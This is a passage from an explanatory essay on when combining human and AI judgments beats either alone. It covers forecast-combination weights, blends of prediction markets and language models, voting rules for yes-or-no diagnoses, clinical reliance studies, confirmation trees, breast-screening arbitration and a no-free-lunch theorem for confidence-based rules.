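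This explains much of what economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Stock and Watson coined the name in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), for the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones whose weights adapt to the data. Estimated weights can vary so much from sample to sample that they are often further from the true optimum than equal weights. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis with showing that a simple average can do better when the best weights are close to equal, and *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites calculations by Elliott in which the possible gains over equal weights are often too small to make up for the estimation error. Economists also combine many forecasts and so have many weights to estimate, whereas combining a doctor's prediction with a model's requires only one.

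Another explanation is that the world changes, so weights fitted to old errors go out of date. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue instead that the usual way of producing combined forecasts can leave tests of different weighting schemes with too little power to detect a real advantage, which favours the naive average by default. They also find that more efficient estimation, where feasible, avoids the problem. If they are right, some of the evidence for equal weights reflects only a failure to detect better ones.

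Equal weights can also beat the typical individual forecast more easily than the best one. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends equal weights as a reasonable starting point and supports combining with 30 comparisons, but these compare the combined forecast with the *typical* individual forecast. As the identity shows, an average always has lower squared error than the typical forecast unless all the forecasts agree. In the hospital example, equal weights score 4.15, which is better than the two parties' average of 6.5 but worse than the model alone. Armstrong advises using different weights when there is good information about which method should be most accurate.

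The best-known proposal for weighting people and models equally comes from Blattberg and Hoch's *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, subtitled "50% Model + 50% Manager". Combining the two raised R² by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better single input. The better input alone must therefore have explained about 56% of the variation in outcomes and the combination about 65%, which cuts the unexplained squared error by roughly a fifth. Blattberg and Hoch cross-validated these results, which guards against weights that only fit the data used to choose them. However, the gains are for combinations in general, not specifically for equal weights. Algebraically, an equal-weight average should beat both inputs if the gap between the manager's and the model's mean squared errors is less than half their mean squared disagreement.

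### Averaging markets and crowds with language models

Forecasting offers the best recent tests, because people and language models (AI systems trained on text, such as the ones behind chatbots) can put probabilities on the same events and the world then supplies the answers. The usual loss is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The human side is often a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. (A market price is a pooled human judgment rather than one person's, and traders can of course use AI too.)

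*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs a language model several times with web searches and merges the results. The system made forecasts on 322 questions from actively traded markets at five dates each, 1,610 forecasts in all, and scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. The researchers then fitted fixed weights of about 0.33 for the AI and 0.67 for the market. On forecasts left out of the fitting, the weighted average scored 0.106, better than either. The accuracy gap and the weights together imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the AI's errors and the market's. Because the two were so close in accuracy, a weighted average could beat both at any correlation below 0.94.

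A year later, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tried the same thing in *ForecastGym*, but neither of their blends beat the market. They collected search results on 150 prediction-market questions in September 2026, while the questions were still open, and gave the stored results to four language models. On the 144 questions with a settled outcome, the average of the four models scored 0.219 just before the event, and the market scored 0.176 (lower is better). Equal weights on models and market gave 0.189. A weight of 0.2 on the models, which Halawi and colleagues had used in 2024 for a blend that beat both a model and a crowd, gave 0.179.

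No other positive weight on the models would have made the average beat the market. The score at equal weights implies a mean squared disagreement between the models and the market of about 0.034, less than the accuracy gap of 0.043. Their errors correlated at about 0.92, above the 0.90 limit for averaging to help. So the difference between this failure and Alur and colleagues' success isn't large. The models in *ForecastGym* were somewhat further behind the market, and their errors were somewhat more like the market's.

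There is also reason to trust the failure more, because Alur and colleagues tested their system on events that were already over, with searches restricted to earlier dates. Tao and colleagues reran some of their own searches after the events and found that, with one search provider, date-filtered results came close to stating the outcome for 92% of the questions. A model given such results scored 0.080, far better than the market. Such leaks would make an AI look both more accurate and more independent of the market than it is. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained leaks, and found that removing every flagged response barely changed the score on another set of questions. Their leakage was probably much smaller, but only forecasts made before the outcome avoid the problem completely.

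Alur and colleagues also report a case where averaging failed, on 76 market questions from a public benchmark. The AI scored 0.075 on these, better than the market's 0.097. The fitted average gave the market a weight of 0.14 and scored 0.079 on questions left out of the fitting, worse than the AI alone. With so few questions the weight was very uncertain (its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.58), and the formula suggests that even the best average would have improved on the AI's score by less than 0.001. The AI may also have already used the market's information. Elsewhere Alur and colleagues report that a version that could see the market price scored 0.075 on these questions, while one that couldn't scored 0.085.

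The largest of these tests found small gains. Tiwari and colleagues took 4,974 resolved questions that already had forecasts, about 90% from markets and forecasting crowds and the rest from statistical models. Four language models answered the questions without searching the web or seeing the existing forecasts. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts after calibration. Even so, a weighted combination that used the same weights for all questions, re-estimated as outcomes came in, improved on the existing forecasts by 1.9%. Some of these weights could be negative, and the combined forecast was also recalibrated. Restricting the weights to between 0 and 1 reduced the gain to 1.3%.

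Letting the weights differ by source raised the gain to 3.35%. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the gain was close to zero. Across markets and crowds, the models' total weight fell from 0.20 on the questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 on those with the most, which would be expected if a large crowd's forecast already reflects most of the information in the models' forecasts. A later test on 1,173 new questions also found a gain, but it was too small a test to rule out zero gain.

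Tiwari and colleagues also tried showing the models the existing forecast before they answered. The possible gain from averaging fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. A model that is shown the market price tends to move towards it, which makes the model more accurate but leaves less disagreement between the two forecasts, so averaging them helps less. In a trading experiment by Tao and colleagues, showing the price to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, cut its disagreement with the market by about half. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. In effect, the model averaged its own forecast with the market's at roughly equal weights, which gave its own forecast too much weight. Averaging can still help after a model has been shown the price. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, asked language models whether particular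 words would come up in companies' earnings calls, gave them the market's probability to evaluate, and found that mixing the answers with that probability improved the predictions further.

So far the human forecasts have mostly been the stronger ones, and averaging has done little where they are much weaker. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared a prediction market on US influenza with the FluSight ensemble, which combines statistical models of the epidemic. The market ranked in the bottom fifth of the participating models by Brier score. The best fixed weight on the market was zero under both the Brier score and a logarithmic score. Under a third score, which measures the accuracy of the whole predicted distribution, the best weight was 0.18, but this improved the score only from 1.885 to 1.873, a difference well within what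 chance could produce.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a venture tournament in which every combination that included humans did worse than the best model alone. The task was to rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise, while fundraising was still under way. About 20 language models took part, along with 346 managers, who compared projects in pairs, and three investors with MBA training, who each ranked all 30. Rankings were scored by their rank correlation with the final result, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, the investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' collective ranking scored 0.19. Combining the best model with the best investor gave 0.67.

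The similarity of the rankings matters here as much as the investor's lower score. Csaszar and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 between the investors' rankings and those of the top models. A combined score of 0.67 is about what equal weights would produce for two rankings correlated at 0.58, and even the best fixed weight would leave the score at about 0.74. If the same two rankings had correlated at only 0.2, equal weights would have given about 0.77 and the investor would have helped.

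The design made a low correlation unlikely. The humans and models all worked from the same 500-word summaries, which left out the product's name, the money raised so far and the comments from backers. An investor who knew something about the founders or the market had little chance to use it, so the tournament is more like Meehl's comparisons, in which both judges have the same information, than a real investment decision. The benchmark was also demanding, because nobody could have known beforehand which of the 20 models would come first. With only 30 projects, even the gap between 0.74 and 0.45 is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.063). The only combination that scored above the best model included no human. It paired Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini, which had scored 0.71 alone, and reached 0.77, a gain over the best model too small to distinguish from luck.

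## Yes-or-no decisions: what happens when the two disagree

A yes and a no have no midpoint, so if the doctor judges a patient to be ill and the model classifies the patient as healthy, a rule has to pick one answer. When they agree, there is normally nothing to pick, so the value of combining them depends almost entirely on how the rule settles disagreements.

When a doctor and a model disagree on a yes-or-no decision, a fixed vote with unequal weights always sides with the one given more weight. Suppose yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the doctor has a weight of 0.3 and the model 0.7, and the answer is yes if the weighted total is above one half. If only the doctor says yes, the total is 0.3 and the answer is no. If only the model says yes, the total is 0.7 and the answer is yes. When the two agree, the vote returns their shared answer, so it matches the model every time. With any unequal weights,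 the vote has exactly the accuracy of the party with more weight and can't beat both. With equal weights, every disagreement is a tie, and flipping a coin to break ties gives an accuracy halfway between the two parties'.

### Requiring both to say yes, or only one

The doctor's vote has no effect because the cut-off is one half. With equal weights, a cut-off of 0.75 gives yes only if both say yes, and a cut-off of 0.25 gives yes if either does. These rules are also fixed, but when the two disagree, the first always answers no and the second always answers yes, regardless of who said which. Campagner and colleagues call them Diagnostic Skepticism and Diagnostic Alertness. Apart from coin flips, the only other fixed rules that keep the answer whenever the two agree are to always follow the human and to always follow the AI.

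Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and the doctor and the model each correctly classify 80% of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth, so that within each group, the doctor is equally likely to be wrong whether the model is right or wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients.

| Rule | Ill patients found (of 100) | Healthy patients wrongly flagged (of 900) | Accuracy |
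|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone, or model alone | 80 | 180 | 80.0% |
| Yes only if both say yes | 64 | 36 | 92.8% |
| Yes if either says yes | 96 | 324 | 67.2% |
| Always no | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |

Requiring both to say "yes" is 12.8 percentage points more accurate than either the doctor or the model alone. The two disagree on 320 patients, and the rule answers "no" for all of them. Because the doctor and the model are equally reliable, their conflicting answers cancel out, and the share of these patients who are ill is the base rate of 10%. "No" is therefore right for 288 of them.

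But always saying no is already 90% accurate. Requiring a yes from both judges improves on that by only 2.8 points, and it finds fewer ill patients than the doctor alone. With judges like these, requiring both is more accurate than either judge alone whenever fewer than half of the patients are ill, and more accurate than always saying no whenever more than about 6% are. Accepting a yes from either judge is the mirror image, and it is more accurate than either alone when more than half of the patients are ill.

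Accuracy also counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. Compared with the model alone, requiring a yes from both avoids 144 false alarms but misses 16 more ill patients. If a missed illness counts for more than nine false alarms, requiring both is worse than either party alone, and accepting a yes from either is better. A hospital therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can say which rule beats both parties.

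### The table of four outcomes

Joint data sort the cases into four groups, according to which of the two parties was right. Suppose the shares are:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 60% | 10% |
| **Human wrong** | 20% | 10% |

The human is right on 70% of cases and the AI on 80%. The casewise oracle fails only on the 10% of cases where both are wrong, so the ceiling is 90%. The oracle's lead over the better party always equals the smaller of the two disagreement shares, which here is the 10% of cases where only the human is right. As in the hotel-review study, the individual accuracies don't determine this share. If the same two parties made independent errors, the ceiling would be 94%.

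A rule that keeps every shared answer is correct in the 60% of cases where both are right, plus the disagreements it resolves correctly. Suppose it uses the human's answer in half of the 10% of cases where only the human is right, and the AI's answer in 80% of the 20% where only the AI is right. Its accuracy is then 60 + 5 + 16 = 81%, just above the AI's 80%. If it uses the AI's answer in only 70% of the cases where only the AI is right, its accuracy falls to 79%, below the AI's.

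As before, such a rule beats the AI only if it is right more often than wrong when it overrides the AI. The same reasoning applies to the human, so complementarity requires two inequalities:

- to beat the AI: correct answers taken from the human > correct AI answers rejected
- to beat the human: correct answers taken from the AI > correct human answers rejected

In the 81% example, the first inequality is 5 > 4 and the second is 16 > 5. In the 79% example, the first fails because 5 is less than 6. If the AI is more accurate than the human, only the first inequality needs checking.

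Siding with the human on a random 30% of disagreements gives 60 + 3 + 14 = 77%, another instance of the constant-weight theorem. To do better than the AI, a rule needs a clue about who is right in a given disagreement. For the 1,000 patients, the answer itself was a clue. "No" was right in 90% of disagreements, whoever gave it, so requiring both parties to say yes worked.

In practice, humans and AI can disagree fairly often. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI systems, such as whether a model is being deceptive or an agent's plan is unsafe. (Not all were yes-or-no questions, but the table works for any question with a right answer.) Committees of three people were right on 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7% and only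 the model on 15.5%, so the ceiling was 78.0%. On the questions held out for testing, pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini had a lower ceiling (74.9%) than pairing either model with humans (at least 78.1%), because the two models' errors overlapped more.

The further the AI is ahead of the humans, the less often a combining rule can wrongly overrule it and still match its accuracy. On Shi and colleagues' questions, a rule that correctly resolved half of the disagreements where the humans were right would need to correctly resolve 59% of those where the AI was right to match Sonnet. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, led the human majority by 19 points. Only the humans were right on 8.9% of the questions, which implies that only the model was right on about 28%. To match GPT-5-mini, the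 same rule would need to correctly resolve about 84% of the disagreements where the model was right.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues add the final decision to the table. For each case they record whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight *reliance patterns*. Pattern 101, for example, means that the human was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. They define two conditions:

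- *Human Correction*: pattern 101 is more common than 010
- *Algorithmic Correction*: pattern 011 is more common than 100

By the first theorem, if the final decision always follows the human and the AI when they agree, the two inequalities above are together necessary and sufficient for complementarity.

People do sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares. On a yes-or-no question this rescues the case if both were wrong (pattern 001) and spoils it if both were right (110). Another theorem shows that the two corrections are still sufficient if rescues are at least as common as spoiled cases. The most general theorem covers every way of reaching a decision. Complementarity holds exactly when

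101 − 010 > 110 − 001 and 011 − 100 > 110 − 001

where each number stands for the frequency of that pattern. The proof is subtraction: take the AI's correct answers away from the final decision's for the first inequality, and the human's for the second.

The remaining theorem concerns *appropriate reliance*, a common goal in the design of AI advice. It requires people to accept correct advice more often than they reject it, and to reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. This isn't enough for complementarity. With the shares of 60, 10, 20 and 10%, a person might correctly resolve 55% of the disagreements where the human is right and 70% of those where the AI is right. That person meets the definition of appropriate reliance but scores 79.5%, below the AI's 80%.

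Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how the doctors handled disagreements.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final decision | Kept a correct answer against a wrong AI | Adopted a correct AI answer |
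|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

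All seven studies achieved augmentation, since the final decision was better than the doctors' unaided one, but only the last three achieved complementarity. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven. Human Correction failed in the first four, the same four in which the AI was more accurate than the doctors.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that doctors in the four failures deferred to the AI too little. This is nearly the opposite of the paper's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI can erode people's willingness to correct it, so that users defer too much and nobody catches its mistakes. Across the four failures, doctors gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI one 169 times, but rejected a correct AI answer 1,339 times. They were good at resisting the AI when it was wrong, but failed to beat it because they resisted it almost as much when it was right. In the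 study of inflammatory lesions, accepting 22 of the 350 correct AI answers they rejected would have been enough to beat it.

Campagner and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, making users commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. All seven studies already did this, and it may have added to the problem by anchoring doctors to their first answers.

The colitis study shows how much the result depends on whether the doctor or the AI is stronger. Its doctors adopted correct AI answers no more often than doctors in the studies where the combination failed, but their combined result still beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone. A doctor who mostly keeps the original answer and occasionally accepts a good correction becomes slightly more accurate than when working alone, which is enough to beat a weaker AI but not a clearly stronger one.

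The spinal study had the largest gain, 9 points, but included only 288 decisions. In five of the seven studies, the AI was simulated. In the colorectal study, doctors diagnosed the same videos twice, at least two weeks apart, and had the AI's advice only the second time. Some of the 418 cases in which they changed an answer that matched the AI's may therefore be ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions.

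### A second person to break ties

If people are poor at deciding when to give up their own answers, a system can leave that decision to someone else. The *hybrid confirmation tree* does this in three steps:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

In *Confirmation trees* (2023), Andersen, Analytis and colleagues proposed consulting a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree. The result is the same as a majority vote of all three, so at least one person always agrees with the final answer, and the AI's answer is rejected only if both people disagree with it. The procedure needs no weights or past data.

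Let p be each person's accuracy and q the AI's, and suppose all their errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is then

p² + 2pq(1 − p)

and the condition for beating the AI is

p² × (1 − q) > (1 − p)² × q

The left side is the share of cases in which both people are right and the AI is wrong, and the right side is the share in which both people are wrong and the AI is right. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, these shares are 9.8% and 7.2%, so the tree is 82.6% accurate, 2.6 percentage points better than the AI. It uses an average of 1.38 human judgments per case. A majority vote of three people, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, would be 78.4% accurate and use an average of 2.42 human judgments per case.

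Real people's errors aren't independent. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, simulated the procedure on six existing data sets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts, by pairing up people who had already judged the same cases. The tree beat the three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. In five of them, people's answers correlated more strongly with each other's than with the AI's, so a second person too often repeated the first person's mistake and outvoted a correct AI.

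The tree also lets a hospital choose its balance of errors. Many AI systems output a probability, and the hospital can set the threshold at which it counts as a yes. If the threshold is so low that every case counts as a yes, one yes from either person is enough. If it is so high that no case does, both people have to say yes. Thresholds in between give compromises that aren't possible with a vote among people alone.

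A later paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person receives the AI's advice and decides. The tree was more accurate on all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The person and the AI disagreed on about a third of cases. The AI alone was right in 21% of all cases, and the person alone in 13%.

| | AI right, first person wrong (21% of cases) | First person right, AI wrong (13% of cases) | Correct answers gained from disagreements |
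|---|---|---|---|
| One person with AI advice | resolved correctly 34% of the time | resolved correctly 80% of the time | 17.5 points |
| Confirmation tree | resolved correctly 71% of the time | resolved correctly 47% of the time | 21.0 points |
| Always following the AI | 100% | 0% | 21.0 points |

The last column multiplies each share by the rate at which the arrangement resolves those cases correctly. People with advice behaved much like the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' failed studies, who tended to keep their own answers whether or not they were right. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with a correct AI twice as often but was much worse at catching the AI's errors. On these averages, the tree does no better than always following the AI. It does better than advice, but mostly because it makes better use of a good AI.

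The tree also takes more human work, because a second person had to judge between 22% of cases (book reviews) and 49% (deceptive hotel reviews). The tie-breaker's skill matters too. On the hotel reviews, people working alone did little better than chance, and the tree did worse than some versions of the advice that came with explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the best people for tie-breaking, so that a senior doctor, for example, would see only the cases where the first doctor and the AI disagree.

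Breast screening in Britain already works similarly. Two people read each mammogram, and further readers *arbitrate* if the first two disagree about recalling the woman for tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with a Google AI on past mammograms from about 45,600 women. The arbitrators worked in pairs and, unlike the tie-breaker in a confirmation tree, could see the AI's markings and the first reader's decision. One of the two screening centres also arbitrated recalls on which both readers agreed.

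Recalling every woman flagged by either the first reader or the AI would have caught 65.4% of cancers and cleared 88.2% of healthy women. With arbitration, screening caught 49.2% of cancers and cleared 96.8% of healthy women, about the same as with two human readers. The cancers include those found up to 39 months later, which is why even good screening catches only about half. Arbitration raised accuracy from roughly 88% to 96%, but accuracy is a poor measure here because recalling nobody would have been 98.4% accurate.

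The arbitrators correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women and wrongly overruled it on 93 women with cancer. By that count, overruling the AI did more good than harm unless one missed cancer is worse than about 25 needless recalls. The cancer's location was known for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked only the wrong place, so they weren't clear successes for the AI.

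Replacing a reader with the AI halved the number of initial readings but cut total reading time by less than half, because the AI and the first reader disagreed more often than two people did. Arbitrations rose by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate total reading time still fell by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. A larger study of the same approach, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found 60.3% more arbitration readings and 32.1% less total time.

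Another option is to keep the human readings and use the AI only to flag cases for extra review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a live trial of this arrangement, in which the AI flagged 1,345 mammograms, or 12.4%. Reviewers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading.

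## Why stated confidence is not enough to set the weights

When a doctor and a model disagree, a rule could follow whichever stated probability is further from 50%. If one puts the chance of severe disease at 10% and the other at 60%, the rule follows the first and predicts no severe disease. This is an adaptive weight of 0 or 1, and it needs no past data. But Peng and colleagues proved that this rule can be less accurate than the worse of the two parties, even when both are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches their track records. The same is true of almost every other rule based only on stated probabilities.

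### Fifteen patients at two hospitals

Suppose a doctor and a model at a city hospital each state the probability of severe disease for 15 patients, using only the values 0.6 and 0.1. At a rural hospital, another doctor and another model state the same probabilities for 15 other patients, but the outcomes are different.

| Doctor's probability | Model's probability | Patients | Severe, city hospital | Severe, rural hospital |
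|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The city doctor gives a 0.6 probability of severe disease to five patients, three of whom have it, and 0.1 to ten patients, one of whom has it, so the doctor is calibrated. The doctor answers yes whenever the probability is above one half, and is right about three of the five and nine of the ten, or 12 of 15. The same counts hold for the city model and for both parties at the rural hospital, so all four are calibrated and 80% accurate.

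The two parties disagree about two patients at each hospital. The more confident party always gives a probability of 0.1, so following it means answering no. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.35, which also means no.

| Rule | Correct, city hospital | Correct, rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone, or model alone | 12 | 12 |
| Follow the more confident party | 11 | 13 |
| Average the two probabilities | 11 | 13 |
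| Yes if either party favours yes | 13 | 11 |

Following the more confident party beats both the human and the AI alone at the rural hospital, but does worse than either at the city hospital. Answering yes whenever either party says yes has the opposite results.

An analyst couldn't tell the two hospitals apart from each party's complete accuracy record and a count of how often each pair of probabilities occurs, because these are identical at both. The hospitals differ only in how often each pair of predictions goes with each outcome, so the analyst needs data that record both predictions and the outcome for each patient. There are 16 ways to assign a yes or a no to the four pairs in the table. Only two of them, always following the doctor and always following the model, get at least 12 patients right at both hospitals.

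### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng and colleagues' theorem extends this to every possible rule of the kind. It covers two or more calibrated parties and yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy as the goal. The rule receives the stated probabilities and nothing else, and it always returns the same answer for the same probabilities. Peng and colleagues call such a rule *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible setting. This is a much lower bar than complementarity. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same party, as long as nobody states a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If that party states exactly 0.5, the rule can answer either way, but it has to answer the same way every time.)

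A rule that sometimes beats both parties by weighing their uncertain probabilities must therefore do worse than both in some other setting. Peng and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" result, after Wolpert and Macready's theorem that an optimization method which does well on some problems must do worse on others.

The proof is a recipe for building a hospital where a given rule fails. Take the rule that follows the more confident party.

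1. Find a pair of probabilities where the rule contradicts the doctor. With the doctor at 0.6 and the model at 0.1, it answers no.
2. Create three patients with that pair of probabilities, and let all three have severe disease. The rule is wrong about every one of them.
3. Restore calibration by adding patients with mild disease. The doctor can't tell two of them from the original three, and so gives them 0.6 as well. The model can't tell another 27 from the original three, and gives them 0.1. Each party recognises the patients added for the other, and correctly gives them a probability of 0.

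| Patients | Disease | Doctor's probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | severe | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | mild | 0.6 | 0 |
| 27 | mild | 0 | 0.1 |

The doctor is now wrong about two patients, the model about three and the rule about at least three. The doctor does better than the rule because 0.6 is above one half, so the severe patients in the doctor's group must outnumber the mild ones.

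So far the rule has only tied with the model. The last step is to repeat the construction with a pair of estimates for which the rule contradicts the model, 0.1 from the doctor and 0.6 from the model. The doctor and model then swap roles, so the model makes two errors, the doctor three and the rule at least three. Both parties remain calibrated when the two groups of patients are pooled. Over all 64 patients, each party makes five errors and the rule makes at least six.

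Any rule that doesn't always follow the doctor contradicts the doctor in at least one case, and the same is true for the model. The recipe therefore works against every rule except always following the doctor and always following the model.

### Certainty is different from high confidence

The recipe fails if a party states a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A calibrated party is always right when it states either, so nobody can construct patients for whom it is wrong. The only safe way to use both parties is therefore for one to make all the decisions and the other to override it only when completely certain. Peng and colleagues describe the second party's job as catching obvious errors. Meehl's professor with the broken leg is close to this case, since anyone who knows about the leg can be almost sure that the professor won't be at the cinema.

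However, the guarantee does not hold when the doctor is only almost sure. Suppose a doctor gives 60 patients a 95% chance of severe disease and 57 of them have it. The three who don't could be the only patients in this group to whom the model gives 40%. The doctor's 95% is correct on average over the 60 patients, but none of the patients on whom the model disagrees has severe disease. If the model also gives 40% to two patients outside this group, both with severe disease, then its 40% is calibrated too. Letting the doctor override the model at 95% would change the model's answer only for the three patients without severe disease, each time from right to wrong.

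A calibrated probability can stop being calibrated once someone also considers the other party's prediction, so a confidence threshold, no matter how high, can't replace checking who was right in past disagreements.

### Two ways out: independent errors or joint data

Many methods do combine predictions successfully. Peng and colleagues examined several and found two features that the theorem's rules lack.

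One is independence. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror if every juror is right more than half of the time and they err independently. Independence would also settle the disagreements at the two hospitals. At both, 4 of the 15 patients have severe disease, which is odds of 4 to 11. If the doctor's and the model's probabilities were independent given the outcome, the odds for a patient with 0.6 and 0.1 would be the product of the two parties' odds divided by the overall odds:

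(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9) ÷ (4 / 11) ≈ 0.46

That is a probability of about 31%, so the best answer would be no. But the true rate among these patients is 100% at the city hospital and 0% at the country hospital. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can generally ensure that a person and an algorithm err independently.

Their other solution is to learn from joint data how the parties' predictions and the outcomes are related, as several methods for setting weights do. At the two hospitals, outcomes for the patients on whom the parties disagree would be enough to show which rule is better, though in practice an analyst would need many more than two such patients.

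Even perfect separate track records can't replace joint data for setting the weights. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) studied a decision-maker who knows exactly how reliable each source is but not how the sources are correlated, and who wants the highest payoff that is guaranteed whatever the correlation. They proved that with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the best strategy is to use the single best source and ignore the others.

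In their example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, while a fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Treating everyone with a cough yields ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient, and treating everyone without a fever yields 6.5. If the two symptoms were independent given the disease, the best policy would be to treat anyone who has a cough or lacks a fever, which would yield 8.75, but with the worst possible correlation it would yield only 7.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than the 8.5 from cough alone.

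This result is stronger than Peng and colleagues' in one way, because it applies to a decision-maker who knows much more than the stated probabilities. It is also more encouraging, because it shows which party to follow. If a hospital has good separate records on the doctor and the model but no joint data, and cares most about the worst case, it should use whichever of the two is better.

When there are more than two possible actions, using both sources can guarantee more than using one. Suppose there is also a flu treatment, with the payoffs reversed. Basing both treatment decisions on the same symptom guarantees 15, while basing the Covid treatment on the cough and the flu treatment on the fever guarantees 17, however the symptoms are correlated. De Oliveira and colleagues show that the best guarantee in such problems comes from basing each part of the decision on the source that is best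 for that part.

### A worst case, not a forecast

The no-free-lunch theorem proves that each rule can fail, but not that failure is likely. Following the more confident party may work in most hospitals, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many. Peng and colleagues suggest that the theorem helps explain why people who see an algorithm's probability rarely achieve complementarity. It supports that explanation only loosely, because a rule that can fail in some settings need not fail in a typical experiment.

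The city hospital is also a strange place. Patients who worry only one party all have severe disease, while only half of those who worry both do. In a more natural case, the risk would rise with each party that is worried. Suppose that at a third hospital, with 150 patients, the pairs come out like this:

| Who gives 0.6 (the others give 0.1) | Patients | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 0 |
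| Doctor only | 20 | 11 |
| Model only | 20 | 11 |
| Both | 20 | 13 |

Both parties are calibrated again, and each is right about 123 patients. The rule of following the more confident party is right about 121, and the rule of accepting a yes from either party is right about 125. The confidence rule can still be less accurate than either party when the patients are not unusual, but here the gap is 1.3 percentage points instead of 6.7.

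The theorem applies only to deterministic rules. It doesn't cover tossing a coin for each patient to decide whom to follow, which on average can't do worse than the worse party. Peng and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two answers. It also doesn't extend to squared error, where averaging the two probabilities can never do worse than the worse party.

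The two hospitals show how much the choice of loss matters. At both, the doctor and the model each have a mean squared error of 0.14, and averaging their probabilities lowers it to 0.132. The average has the same error at both hospitals because that error depends only on the parties' own errors and how much they disagree. At the city hospital, however, averaging gives worse yes-or-no answers than either party, so the hospital could safely use it to estimate risk but not to make decisions.

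### Calibration after combining

A smaller flaw in those averaged probabilities is that they aren't calibrated, even though both inputs are. The average gives 0.35 to the two patients in dispute, but both have severe disease in the city and neither does in the country. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that when calibrated forecasts sometimes differ, any weighted average that gives each of them some weight is uncalibrated and errs toward too little confidence.

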